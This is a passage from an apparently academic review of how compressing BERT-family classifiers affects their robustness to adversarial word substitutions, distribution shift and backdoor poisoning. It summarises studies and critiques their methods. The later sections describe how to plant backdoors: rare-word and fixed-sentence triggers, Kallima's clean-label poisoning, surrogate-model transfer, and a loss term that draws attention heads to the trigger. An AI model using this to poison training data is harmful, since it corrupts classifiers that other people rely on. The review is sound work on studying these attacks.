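Other comparisons involving larger models are harder to interpret because the models differed in more than size. *PromptRobust* (2023) reports no clear correlation between size and robustness when an attacker alters the prompt, but developers had fine-tuned its models in different ways. Turbal and colleagues attacked Gemma 2B and Phi-2, which each have at least 2 billion parameters. Their attacks succeeded 55.9% and 50.0% of the time after direct training, compared with 46.5% for BERT-base. However, they trained the whole network in BERT and only a small set of added parameters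 in the two larger models. In the 2026 PivotAttack study, on all five datasets, a fully fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters lost a smaller share of its correct answers than BERT did, but it had also been pretrained on far more data.

### Stored parameters and computation

In the BERT and Pythia families, a model with more parameters also does more computation on each text. This pattern doesn't always hold when comparing ALBERT with BERT, because ALBERT's layers share weights. ALBERT-base stores nearly the same number of parameters as BERT Mini, but its layers do about as much computation per token as BERT-base's. That is roughly 27 times the computation in Mini's four layers, which contain only 3.2 million parameters.

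In the capacity argument, $p$ is the number of parameters that training can set independently, so ALBERT's shared layer counts only once. If $p$ determined robustness, ALBERT should be about as easy to fool as BERT-Mini. If the amount of processing mattered more, ALBERT's robustness should be closer to that of BERT-base.

ALBERT's results under PivotAttack were within 4 points of BERT's on four of the five datasets, but it was much easier to fool on SST-2. ALBERT stores about a ninth as many parameters as BERT and was not consistently weaker, which is evidence against a strong effect of stored parameters, at least in this range of sizes. The results don't show that more computation protects a model, because it may be that neither stored parameters nor computation matters much here, and other differences between the two models could hide a real effect.

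A better test would start from the ALBERT paper, in which Lan and colleagues trained the same design with and without shared layer weights. Attacking fine-tuned copies of both versions would vary the number of stored parameters while keeping depth and computation the same. Attacking versions that use the shared layer six times and twelve times would keep the number of stored parameters the same but change depth and computation together. Comparing DistilBERT with BERT can't separate any of these explanations, because removing half the layers reduces parameters, depth and computation at once.

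## Experiments that compress BERT

Some experiments shrink one BERT classifier in several ways and run the same attack on every version. The main ones date from 2021. In most of them, the smaller versions were slightly easier to fool than the original. One method, which only rounds the model's numbers, raised accuracy after the attack about fivefold, but part of that gain may come from a weakness in the attack.

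### Nine compressed versions of BERT

In *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, a dataset for predicting whether one sentence follows from another. They then used TextFooler to attack this classifier and nine compressed versions of it. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, in percent, and the average number of queries the attack made per text.

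| Version | Method | Layers | Clean | After attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | Ordinary fine-tuning | 12 | 84.5 | 8.1 | 89.6 |
| Truncated BERT | Keep six of the original's layers and fine-tune them on the correct labels | 6 | 81.1 | 4.4 | 78.0 |
| Pure distillation | Keep the same six layers and train them only to match the original's probabilities | 6 | 81.1 | 6.2 | 80.1 |
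| BERT-PKD | As above, but also match the original's internal vectors | 6 | 81.3 | 6.4 | 81.9 |
| DistilBERT | Distil during pretraining, then fine-tune | 6 | 82.4 | 5.9 | 80.8 |
| TinyBERT | Distil layer by layer during pretraining, then fine-tune | 6 | 82.7 | 6.7 | 82.1 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | Gradually replace the original's layers with fewer new ones | 6 | 81.8 | 8.3 | 89.7 |
| Head pruning | Remove 45% of the attention heads, the parallel units within each attention step | 12 | 80.9 | 9.1 | 90.5 |
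| Quantization-aware training | Round numbers to 8 bits during training | 12 | 83.4 | 6.8 | 82.7 |
| Post-training quantization | Round numbers to 8 bits after training | 12 | 80.7 | 40.2 | 91.6 |

TextFooler turned 89% to 95% of each version's correct answers into wrong ones, except for the last version, where it turned about half. These shares are approximate because the clean accuracies come from the GLUE benchmark's server, which keeps its test labels private, so Xu and colleagues probably ran the attack on other texts.

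DistilBERT's after-attack accuracy was 2.2 points lower than the original BERT's. Xu and colleagues averaged three runs, which varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, but they don't state how many texts they attacked. With 1,000 texts, the standard error of the 2.2-point gap would be about 1.1 points. The 3.7-point gap between truncated BERT and the original is less likely to be due to chance.

The timing of the distillation made no clear difference. The two models distilled during pretraining scored 5.9% and 6.7%, and the two distilled on MNLI scored 6.2% and 6.4%.

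### Fewer layers or imitation

DistilBERT has fewer layers than BERT and was trained to imitate it, and either difference could make it easier to fool. The truncated and purely distilled versions help to separate the two. They have the same six layers, starting weights and clean accuracy, but the truncated version was trained on the correct labels and the distilled version on the original BERT's probabilities. The distilled version had the higher after-attack accuracy, 6.2% against 4.4%. Imitation therefore seems to have helped, so the missing layers are a better explanation for DistilBERT's weakness.

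BERT-of-Theseus complicates this explanation because it also has six layers but was as robust as the original BERT. Its training starts with a mixture of old and new layers and ends with only the new ones, so each new layer learns to do the work of the layers it replaces. The training uses the correct labels and no distillation loss. A six-layer BERT can evidently keep the original's limited robustness, so the training method must matter as well as the depth.

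Xu and colleagues also added distillation to three of the other methods. The table compares after-attack accuracy with each kind of training target.

| Starting model | Trained on correct labels | Trained on the original's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Six layers of BERT | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| BERT after head pruning | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| BERT after post-training quantization | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| BERT-of-Theseus | 8.3 | 8.0 |

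Distillation helped in three of the four comparisons, and the one decrease was small. None of these results suggests that training a classifier to imitate BERT makes it much easier to fool.

A student can also imitate BERT closely on ordinary texts without matching its robustness. Xu and colleagues measure this resemblance with *probability loyalty*,

$$L_p = 1 - \sqrt{D_{JS}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' probabilities for the same text. $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far each distribution is from their average. Identical probabilities give a loyalty of 1. If one model gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.8 and 0.2, loyalty is about 0.9. The purely distilled model had the highest loyalty of the six-layer models, 89.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, and BERT-of-Theseus had the lowest, 82.5. BERT-of-Theseus was nevertheless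 the most robust of the six.

### Why rounding seems to help

Post-training quantization stores a trained model's numbers at lower precision without training it again. Neshaei, Boreshban and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Quantization on the Robustness of Transformer-based Text Classifiers*, use a common formula,

$$r = S(q - Z)$$

where $r$ is the original number, $q$ is the stored integer, $S$ is the step between neighbouring values and $Z$ is the integer that represents zero. Suppose a set of weights ranges from −1.00 to 1.55. Eight bits can represent 256 integers, from 0 to 255, so $S$ is 2.55/255, or 0.01, and $Z$ is 100. A weight of 0.4237 becomes the integer 142, which represents 0.42. A weight of 0.4181 becomes the same integer, so the model can no longer distinguish the two.

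Rounding BERT in this way raised its after-attack accuracy from 8.1% to 40.2% on MNLI and from 7.5% to 26.5% on SST-2. But when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the quantized MNLI model again, its after-attack accuracy fell to 7.1%, slightly below the original model's.

Xu and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as regularisation, keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. If so, fine-tuning had given BERT subtle distinctions that TextFooler could exploit, rounding removed some of them, and further training restored them. Head pruning fits the same pattern on a smaller scale. It raised after-attack accuracy from 8.1% to 9.1%, and further fine-tuning lowered it to 7.2%.

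Another possibility is that rounding makes adversarial examples harder to find without making them rarer. TextFooler relies on small changes in the model's probabilities, and rounding errors can hide those changes or put them in the wrong order. The effect could be large, since TextFooler is much weaker when it picks words at random.

However, low precision alone can't explain the 40.2% after-attack accuracy, because the model from quantization-aware training also uses 8-bit numbers and scored only 6.8%. The 40.2% model differs in that its weights never adapted to the rounding. Its clean accuracy fell by 3.8 points, and its probability loyalty of 80.8 was the lowest of the nine compressed versions. Such large errors could have removed overfitted detail, misled the attack's search, or both.

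The query counts are a further reason for doubt. A failed attack has to go through the whole list of words, so attacking a model that resists half of all attacks should take many more queries. The quantized model was 32.1 points more robust than the original, but attacking it took only 2.0 more queries. By comparison, attacking truncated BERT took 11.6 fewer queries, though it was only 3.7 points less robust.

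One possible explanation is that many attacks succeeded during the search, but the model labelled the altered text correctly when it was scored again. TextFooler stops at the first change of label, so the final text may be only just past the model's decision boundary. Some forms of quantization recalculate $S$ and $Z$ as the model runs, and a slight change in rounding could change the label back. Xu and colleagues don't discuss the query counts, so this is a guess.

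### Quantization in other studies

Neshaei and colleagues tested both BERT and DistilBERT and also found large gains from quantization. They generated altered texts with TextFooler, PWWS and a third attack, PSO, which improves a population of altered texts by evolutionary search. They gave the same texts to the original and quantized models. The table shows after-attack accuracy (%) on SST-2 with and without quantization.

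| Model | TextFooler | PSO | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5.99 → 27.00 | 6.96 → 16.04 | 12.00 → 55.70 |
| DistilBERT | 3.69 → 26.95 | 6.96 → 16.54 | 14.20 → 45.50 |

Clean accuracy barely changed, falling from 94.12% to 93.52% for BERT and staying at 89.68% for DistilBERT. On the Emotion dataset, quantization raised after-attack accuracy by 4 to 22 points. Without quantization, DistilBERT's after-attack accuracy was lower than BERT's in four of the six combinations of dataset and attack, equal in one and higher in one. The gap never exceeded 2.3 points.

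The description suggests that the attacks altered texts to fool the unquantized models. If so, this experiment tested whether the same texts also fool the quantized ones. Altered texts usually fool other models less often than the model they were made to fool. In the FireBERT experiments, a freshly fine-tuned BERT correctly labelled at least half of the altered texts that had almost always fooled another copy. Quantized BERT correctly labelled only 27.0% of TextFooler's SST-2 texts. The datasets differ, but the result suggests that quantized BERT still shares most of the original's weaknesses.

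The same problem affects Neshaei and colleagues' claim that quantization protects BERT better than adversarial training. Under TextFooler on Emotion, adversarial training raised after-attack accuracy from 2.00% to 5.25%, while quantization raised it to 19.90%. The comparison would be biased towards quantization if TextFooler searched for weaknesses in the adversarially trained model but only reused old texts against the quantized one.

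A better test would attack the quantized model directly, try every text that had fooled the unquantized model, and count a success if either worked. Defences have failed under closer testing before. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) describes how distillation seemed to protect neural networks against gradient-based attacks until Carlini and Wagner designed stronger attacks that it didn't stop.

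Newer work on larger models shows no sign of a fivefold gain. *UniComp* (2026) compares compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial texts. The uncompressed model scores 44.2 for robustness, three quantized versions score between 42.3 and 48.1, and four pruned versions score between 21.3 and 40.9. (Under the printed definition of the score, higher values would be worse, but the comparison treats them as better.) Because the texts are fixed, there is no search for rounding to disrupt. The small changes after quantization are therefore consistent with the idea that much of the gain for BERT came from disrupting the search, although the model and the quantization methods also differ from those in the BERT experiments.

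*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) reports that quantization generally made code-writing models with 1 to 3 billion parameters more robust to word-level attacks. Its effect under character-level attacks depended on the model and dataset.

### Two students on film reviews

The 2021 RoSearch study compares BERT with two distilled students on SST-2: the six-layer PKD model and AdaBERT, a much smaller convolutional network designed by automated search. Guo and colleagues attacked all three models directly with TextFooler.

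| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110M | 92.3% | 12.4% | 19.3% | 169 |
| PKD | 67M | 90.7% | 6.2% | 14.7% | 121 |
| AdaBERT | 6.4M | 89.0% | 7.1% | 14.0% | 113 |

The attack overturned about 87% of BERT's correct answers, 93% of PKD's and 92% of AdaBERT's. It also needed fewer queries and changed fewer words to fool the students than to fool BERT. On AG's News, after-attack accuracy was 27.0% for BERT and 18.7% for PKD, although their clean accuracies were almost identical. These gaps are larger than the one between BERT and BERT-PKD on MNLI, but in the same direction.

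Guo and colleagues suggest that the students are weak because they have less capacity, learned from a teacher that wasn't robust, and weren't designed to resist attacks. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, since AdaBERT has about a tenth as many parameters as PKD and was slightly more robust on SST-2. The teacher's weakness could explain why the students are easy to fool, but not why they are easier to fool than the teacher.

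The students' weaknesses also differ from BERT's. In tests by Guo and colleagues, texts that had fooled BERT fooled PKD only 43.6% of the time and AdaBERT 46.3%. BERT was a slightly better surrogate than the students were for each other. Texts made against AdaBERT fooled PKD 39.0% of the time, and texts made against PKD fooled AdaBERT 43.5% of the time.

Guo and colleagues then used an evolutionary search to look for a more robust small model. The search keeps 100 designs and repeatedly picks two at random, deletes the worse one, and adds a slightly altered copy of the better one. It distils each new design from BERT and scores it by

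$$\text{clean accuracy} + \text{after-attack accuracy} - 2 \times \text{parameters in millions}$$

with both accuracies in percent. The best model on SST-2 had 24 million parameters and an after-attack accuracy of 45.8%, nearly four times BERT's. Its clean accuracy was only 84.1%, a loss of 8.2 points. A small distilled model can evidently resist TextFooler much better than BERT does. But the search selected designs for their resistance to TextFooler, and Guo and colleagues tested the winner with the same attack, so it might do worse against a different one.

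### A shared test with high scores

*How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT with five six-layer models on one shared set of altered texts. The average scores over seven GLUE tasks were 80.2 for BERT, 75.9 for DistilBERT and 79.9 for the best student. These scores are far higher than the after-attack accuracies in the other 2021 experiments, although Li and colleagues also used TextFooler.

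Li and colleagues ran TextFooler against all six models, letting it replace at most 15% of the words in a text, and took an equal number of altered texts from each. Only one-sixth of the texts therefore came from an attack on BERT. The rest test whether attacks on other models transfer to BERT.

The method of selecting texts probably raised the scores further. Li and colleagues gave each altered text a quality score,

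$$\cos\big(h(x), h(x')\big)$$

where $h(x)$ and $h(x')$ are the final classification vectors that the attacked model computes for the original and altered texts. They discarded texts that scored outside the range from 0.5 to 0.99 and kept the best of the rest. If "best" means most similar, this favours texts that barely changed the vector from which the model predicts the label. Such texts are the least likely to have fooled it.

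The MNLI result shows that the test set contains failed attacks. The set has 6,000 texts, 1,000 of them made against BERT. If BERT had mislabelled all of those and got everything else right, its accuracy would have been 83.3%. Its actual accuracy was 89.8%, or at most 612 errors, so it labelled at least 388 of the texts made against it correctly. This accuracy is higher than BERT's 84.6% on unaltered MNLI texts, so the selected texts must be easier than average.

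The average gap between BERT and DistilBERT is 4.2 points, and half of it comes from CoLA, the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Replacing a word can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so some of the original labels may no longer be correct. On SST-2 the gap is 2.1 points, about the same as the 1.8-point gap on unaltered texts.

The best student, ComKD, has DistilBERT's architecture and starting weights but a different distillation procedure. During training, a generator masks 30% of the tokens in a text and fills them in so as to maximise

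$$\|T(x') - S(x')\|^2$$

where $T$ and $S$ are the raw scores of the teacher and the student. The student then learns to match the teacher on these altered texts. ComKD scored 4.0 points higher than DistilBERT on the shared test, but its average on the same seven tasks without altered texts was also 4.1 points higher. The gain on altered texts therefore doesn't show that the new procedure made the student more robust in its own right.

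### Learning from a robust teacher

Ordinary BERT has little robustness, so a fairer test of whether students inherit robustness would start with a teacher trained to resist attacks. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, writes that with an appropriate procedure, a student "inherits not only the accuracy but also the robustness" of its teacher. Maloyan makes this claim in a review of existing methods and gives no experiment to support it.

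Guo and colleagues had already tested a simple version of the idea with poor results. They fine-tuned BERT on adversarial examples, which raised its after-attack accuracy on SST-2 from 12.4% to 21.3% and barely affected its clean accuracy. But an AdaBERT student distilled from this more robust teacher had an after-attack accuracy of 7.3%, compared with 7.1% for one distilled from ordinary BERT. When they added the teacher's adversarial examples to the distillation data, the figures were 7.9% and 7.6% respectively.

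Ordinary distillation rewards the student for matching the teacher on the training texts. It doesn't control how the student's answer changes when a few words change. Two models can give the same probabilities for "a refreshingly novel ride" and different ones after an attacker replaces "ride". Adversarial distillation, one of the methods Maloyan reviews, adds a term to the training loss:

$$\max_{x'\text{ near }x} \ell\big(S(x'), T(x')\big)$$

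Here $\ell$ measures the disagreement between student and teacher, so the student must match the teacher even on the altered text where they disagree most. The RoSearch experiment instead added examples made against the teacher, which were not chosen to find the student's current mistakes. Its failure is therefore evidence against simple distillation from a robust teacher, but not against adversarial distillation.

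Recent work on adversarial distillation, most of which does not study word substitution, gives some support to both views. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* cites research in which adversarial training produces robustness and distillation transfers it efficiently. But *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that even the most robust teachers can produce students with poor robustness. Its tests use attacks that make small numerical changes to the input, so the results may not apply to attacks that replace words.

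In the RoSearch study, training the student itself on adversarial examples had a much larger effect, but it also substantially reduced accuracy on unaltered texts (clean accuracy). AdaBERT's after-attack accuracy rose from 7.1% to 22.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 73.4%. PKD's after-attack accuracy rose from 6.2% to 14.0%, and its clean accuracy fell by 7.0 points. BERT, the larger model, gained 8.9 points of after-attack accuracy and lost only 0.2 points of clean accuracy, which fits the argument that robust training needs capacity.

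### Texts that nobody optimised

Compression can also affect how a classifier copes with *distribution shift*, a difference between training and test data that no attacker has optimised against the model. A classifier trained on short professional film reviews may have to label long amateur ones, for example. The two kinds of test measure different error rates:

$$\text{attack: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\text{error}(x')\Big] \qquad \text{shift: } \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\text{error}(x)\big]$$

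An attacker takes texts from the usual distribution and searches for the worst alteration of each one, while under distribution shift every model receives the same texts, drawn from a different distribution. Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy much less than an attack does. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020), BERT-base lost 4.4 points when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDB, whereas TextFooler typically lowers its accuracy on SST-2 by about 80 points.

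Hendrycks and colleagues conclude, partly from results on ReCoRD, that distillation can reduce robustness to distribution shift. ReCoRD tests reading comprehension using articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Tested on | Trained on | DistilBERT | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Mail | Daily Mail | 36.7 | 48.2 |
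| Daily Mail | CNN | 34.8 | 46.7 |
| CNN | CNN | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| CNN | Daily Mail | 43.9 | 51.8 |

DistilBERT is much worse than BERT at the task, but a change of news source between training and testing hardly lowers its score more than BERT's. On the Daily Mail questions, training on CNN articles instead of Daily Mail articles lowers DistilBERT's score by 1.9 points and BERT's by 1.5. On the CNN questions, training on Daily Mail articles instead lowers DistilBERT's score by 1.1 points and BERT's by 1.4. The gaps are larger when a model trained on CNN is compared across the two test sets, with DistilBERT scoring 10.2 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN and BERT about 6.5 points lower. Those gaps also reflect the difficulty of the Daily Mail questions, which are harder for both models whichever articles they trained on.

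The other results of Hendrycks and colleagues are mixed. On MNLI, when models trained on telephone conversations were tested on sentence pairs from letters, accuracy fell by 1.9 points for DistilBERT but rose by 0.9 for BERT. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained models on reviews of one kind of restaurant and tested them on reviews of three others. Over the twelve combinations, DistilBERT's accuracy rose by about half a point on average, and BERT's fell by 0.8.

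DistilBERT had a clearer disadvantage at recognising unfamiliar texts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2 and used low confidence as a sign that a text wasn't a film review. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unrelated texts, DistilBERT wrongly flagged 42.5% of the film reviews and BERT-base 33.0%.

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, used harder test sets, designed to expose shortcuts. A model trained on MNLI can often guess that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. HANS contains sentence pairs for which that guess is wrong, such as pairs that swap who did something to whom. To compare a compressed model with BERT, Du and colleagues calculate the *relative bias*

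$$\mathcal{F}_{bias} = \frac{(A_{dev} - A_{shift})/A_{dev} \text{ for the compressed model}}{(A_{dev} - A_{shift})/A_{dev} \text{ for BERT}}$$

where $A_{dev}$ is accuracy on ordinary texts and $A_{shift}$ is accuracy on the shifted ones. A value above 1 means that the compressed model loses a larger share of its accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent on MNLI and HANS, and the relative bias averaged over MNLI and two other tasks.

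| Model | MNLI | HANS | Average relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 1 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM, another distilled model | 83.1 | 51.4 | 1.162 |
| Truncated BERT | 80.8 | 51.6 | 1.155 |
| Six layers pretrained without distillation | 81.6 | 52.2 | 1.130 |

All four small models have 66 million parameters. On HANS, they do clearly worse than BERT and little better than random guessing, which would score about 50%. Du and colleagues also infer that distillation adds to the problem, because the two distilled models have the highest average bias. The differences are too small to support this. DistilBERT's average is only 0.004 above truncated BERT's, and a model's bias score rises when it does better on ordinary texts. The two models score almost the same on HANS, so most of the difference in their bias on MNLI comes from DistilBERT's higher accuracy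 there.

Distillation's advantage over truncation under TextFooler therefore didn't carry over to these test sets. Pruning also had different effects under attack and on HANS. Xu and colleagues found that removing 45% of BERT's attention heads slightly raised its accuracy under attack. When Du and colleagues removed about 20% during fine-tuning, accuracy on HANS fell by 4 to 6 points, although accuracy on ordinary MNLI texts hardly changed. The two pruned models aren't quite comparable, because the one in the attack experiment had no further training, and its gain disappeared when it was fine-tuned.

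## Experiments that plant backdoors

Smaller versions of BERT are often slightly easier to fool with reworded texts, but experiments with poisoned training data don't show the same pattern. In the broadest comparison, of ten attacks, BERT and DistilBERT learned backdoors about equally well. There is much less evidence on ALBERT.

### How a classifier learns a trigger

Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT on film reviews, and a few hundred of the training reviews contain the rare word "cf" and have the label "positive". Two things can then make the classifier predict "positive", the content of the review and the trigger. Chen and colleagues write this as

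$$P(y_t \mid x, \tau) \propto P(y_t \mid x) \times P(y_t \mid \tau)$$

where $y_t$ is the attacker's chosen label, $x$ is the content and $\tau$ is the trigger. The formula assumes that the model treats content and trigger as independent evidence, which is a simplification.

With two equally common labels, multiplying these probabilities and rescaling is the same as adding log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{positive})}{P(\text{negative})} = c + t$$

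Here $c$ is the evidence from the content and $t$ is the evidence from the trigger. Fine-tuning increases the total until the model assigns a high probability $p$ to the label it was given. The increase is proportional to $1 - p$. If the content alone brings $p$ to 0.98, then $1 - p$ is only 0.02, and the trigger's share of the evidence hardly grows.

The table uses invented numbers to compare three kinds of poisoned review. In each case, training continues until the model is 99% sure of "positive", which corresponds to a total of 4.60. The last column shows the result when the attacker later adds the trigger to a negative review with content evidence of −3.00.

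| Poisoned training review | Evidence from content | First push | Evidence the trigger must add | Triggered negative review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, correct label | 3.89 (98% positive) | 0.02 | 0.70 | 9% positive |
| Positive but made harder, correct label | 0.85 (70% positive) | 0.30 | 3.75 | 68% positive |
| Negative, wrong label | −3.00 (5% positive) | 0.95 | 7.60 | 99% positive |

Wrong labels work so well because they contradict the content, so only the trigger can explain them. Making a correctly labelled review harder to classify has a similar but weaker effect, because its content no longer fully explains the label. But fine-tuning also teaches the model to classify the harder texts by their content. Chen and colleagues note that the difference may shrink as training goes on.

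Clean accuracy drops little because $t$ is zero when the trigger is absent, and a rare word such as "cf" is absent from nearly every ordinary review. In the Kallima experiments, the largest drop was 2.9 points on the offensive-message dataset OLID, equivalent to about 25 of its 859 test messages.

A backdoor also changes how much attention trigger words receive inside the network. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, measured how much attention each token received from the others. In a clean BERT, trigger words received an average weight of 0.042, about the same as other words. In a backdoored BERT they received 0.125, and 0.890 in the 1% of attention heads that focused on them most, which is only one or two of BERT-base's 144 heads.

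Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, gives the example of an attention head that attends to "brilliant" in a clean review but switches to "entirely" when that word is the trigger. Removing such heads improved accuracy on triggered texts, which suggests they help cause the wrong prediction.

### Making correctly labelled texts harder

Kallima, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the idea in the middle row of the table. It substitutes words to make texts from the target class harder to classify, then adds the trigger and keeps the correct label. One training sentence, "Campanella gets the tone just right", became "Campanona gets the hue just correct". The model classified the new sentence as negative, although a person would still call it positive.

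Chen and colleagues tested four triggers on BERT: altered characters, rare words, a fixed sentence, and the style of back-translated text. Each table cell gives three success rates, in percent: with wrong labels, with correct labels, and with correct labels on texts that Kallima had made harder.

| Trigger | SST-2 | OLID | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 87.72 / 54.41 / 82.64 | 91.32 / 81.81 / 90.36 | 69.32 / 40.94 / 63.27 |
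| Rare words | 100 / 56.21 / 98.79 | 100 / 87.41 / 99.77 | 100 / 91.72 / 99.87 |
| Fixed sentence | 100 / 95.33 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.75 / 100 |
| Back-translation | 81.03 / 66.72 / 80.02 | 92.06 / 88.11 / 93.24 | 78.60 / 32.83 / 71.58 |

The poisoning rate, as a share of the target class, was 10% for SST-2 and AG's News and 5% for OLID.

With a rare word as the trigger on SST-2, correct labels lowered the success rate from 100% to 56.21%, and making the texts harder raised it to 98.79%. The drop may have been larger than it looks, because Chen and colleagues measure success on "a backdoored testing dataset" and don't say whether it leaves out texts that already belong to the target class, which can count as successes even if the trigger has no effect. The lowest rates suggest that it includes them. No rate is below 54% on SST-2, where half the texts are positive. The lowest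 is 33% on AG's News, where a quarter of the articles are world news, and 82% on OLID, where most messages are inoffensive.

If half the SST-2 test texts were already positive, a rate of 56.21% would mean that the model called only 12% to 20% of the triggered negative reviews positive. The share would be 12% if the model labelled every triggered positive review correctly, and 20% if it labelled 92% of them correctly. Even a clean BERT mislabels about 8% of SST-2 sentences, so the rare word would have had little effect. By the same calculation, the 98.79% with Kallima would mean that the model called at least 97.6% of the triggered negative reviews positive.

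Kallima could improve only slightly on the fixed sentence "I watch this movie", which already succeeded 95.33% of the time with correct labels, perhaps because a four-word sentence is easier to detect than one odd token. When the trigger was altered characters, Kallima raised the success rate by 20 points if they were at the start of a text but by only 1 point if they were at the end. Chen and colleagues suggest that triggers at the end are more likely to interfere with the word substitutions.

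To check that the harder texts were still correctly labelled, Chen and colleagues asked five people to label 60 SST-2 texts for each trigger, 20 of them Kallima texts. The annotators agreed with the Kallima labels about as often as with those of ordinary correctly labelled poison, and much more often than with wrong labels. This is reassuring, but 20 texts are too few to detect a small increase in label errors.

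### Poison made on one model and learned by another

An attacker who doesn't know the victim model must use a surrogate model to choose the substitutions. Chen and colleagues generated poisoned data with BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and an ensemble of the three, then trained each of the three models on it. They conclude that the ensemble's poisoned data transferred best. They don't claim that any of the three models was easier to poison than the others, and the experiment wasn't designed to settle that.

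Later studies also found that poison transfers well between these models. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), the attacker uses a surrogate model to choose which correctly labelled texts to poison. Choices made with BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT worked well against all three, while those made with an LSTM were usually less effective against the transformers, particularly on the IMDB dataset. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) reports that an attack developed with BERT as the surrogate also beat a simpler attack when ALBERT or DistilBERT was the victim.

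This agrees with the results for test-time attacks, where altered texts transferred more easily between similar models. But if poisoned examples made using BERT also work on DistilBERT, that may only mean the same texts are hard for both models to classify. To compare how easily the models learn a trigger, researchers would need to train both on the same poisoned examples, using few enough that the attack sometimes fails.

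### Comparing models with little poison

Suppose model A reliably learns a trigger from 30 poisoned texts and model B needs 150. An attacker who poisons 346 texts, as Chen and colleagues did on SST-2, would succeed nearly 100% of the time against both. With 69 poisoned texts, or 1% of the training set, the attack would work on A and mostly fail on B. Success rates near 100% therefore mean that both models received enough poisoned texts, but they don't measure how many each model needed.

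*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports 100% attack success against an LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa on one dataset at poisoning rates of 3% or more. On SST, a related set of film-review sentences, a rate of 1% gave 100% success against BERT and RoBERTa but 0% against the LSTM. The paper concludes that more modern models are more vulnerable to its attack. A model that needs fewer examples to learn a new task may also need fewer to learn a trigger.

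Lyu and colleagues made the most useful comparison of BERT and DistilBERT. They tested ten backdoor attacks across these models and RoBERTa, with only 1% of the training data poisoned. Some of the attacks only add poisoned texts, while others also interfere with the model's weights. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of the nine attacks run on all three models.

| Task and labels | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
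|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, wrong labels | 81.6 | 82.9 | 87.0 |
| SST-2, correct labels | 36.7 | 38.5 | 28.3 |
| Toxic messages, correct labels | 22.7 | 22.7 | 23.9 |
| AG's News, correct labels | 62.5 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

The averages for BERT and DistilBERT are within 2 points of each other in every row. Including the tenth attack, which Lyu and colleagues didn't run on RoBERTa, makes BERT's average on SST-2 with correct labels slightly higher than DistilBERT's, at 41.9% against 40.0%. Over the 30 comparisons with correct labels, the attack succeeded more often against BERT in 16 and against DistilBERT in 12, with two ties.

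The gap between the models was much larger for individual attacks. On AG's News, a fixed-sentence trigger succeeded 59.4% of the time against BERT and 91.5% against DistilBERT, while a trigger based on sentence structure succeeded 82.1% of the time against BERT and 49.2% against DistilBERT. A study that used only one of these attacks would have found a large difference between the models, but the trigger would have determined which model looked more vulnerable.

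RoBERTa's results on SST-2 fit the explanation behind Kallima. RoBERTa classified ordinary reviews more accurately than BERT, so it relied less on the trigger when the labels were correct, and the attacks' average success rate was 8 points lower than against BERT. With wrong labels, that advantage disappears, and the attacks' success rate was 5 points higher. But RoBERTa was slightly easier to poison than BERT on the other two tasks even with correct labels, so accuracy on ordinary texts can't be the only factor.

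Comparisons between the tasks are less reliable, because the same poisoning rate can produce very different numbers of poisoned examples. One percent of the standard SST-2 training set is 69 sentences, while 1% of AG's News is 1,200 articles. This difference could explain much of the higher success on AG's News.

Low success rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. BERT misclassified about 10% of ordinary SST-2 sentences in these experiments, so the lowest attack success rate for BERT with correct labels, 14.5%, may reflect very little learning. The problem is worse for triggers that rewrite the whole text. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that converting a sentence to another style can change its true label. The test would then count a correct answer as a successful attack. Subtracting the success rate for an unpoisoned model on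 the same texts would remove much of this effect.

DistilBERT's six layers have plenty of capacity for a simple trigger. Lyu and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards randomly chosen attention heads for focusing on the trigger:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{clean} + \mathcal{L}_{poisoned} - (\text{average attention to the trigger})$$

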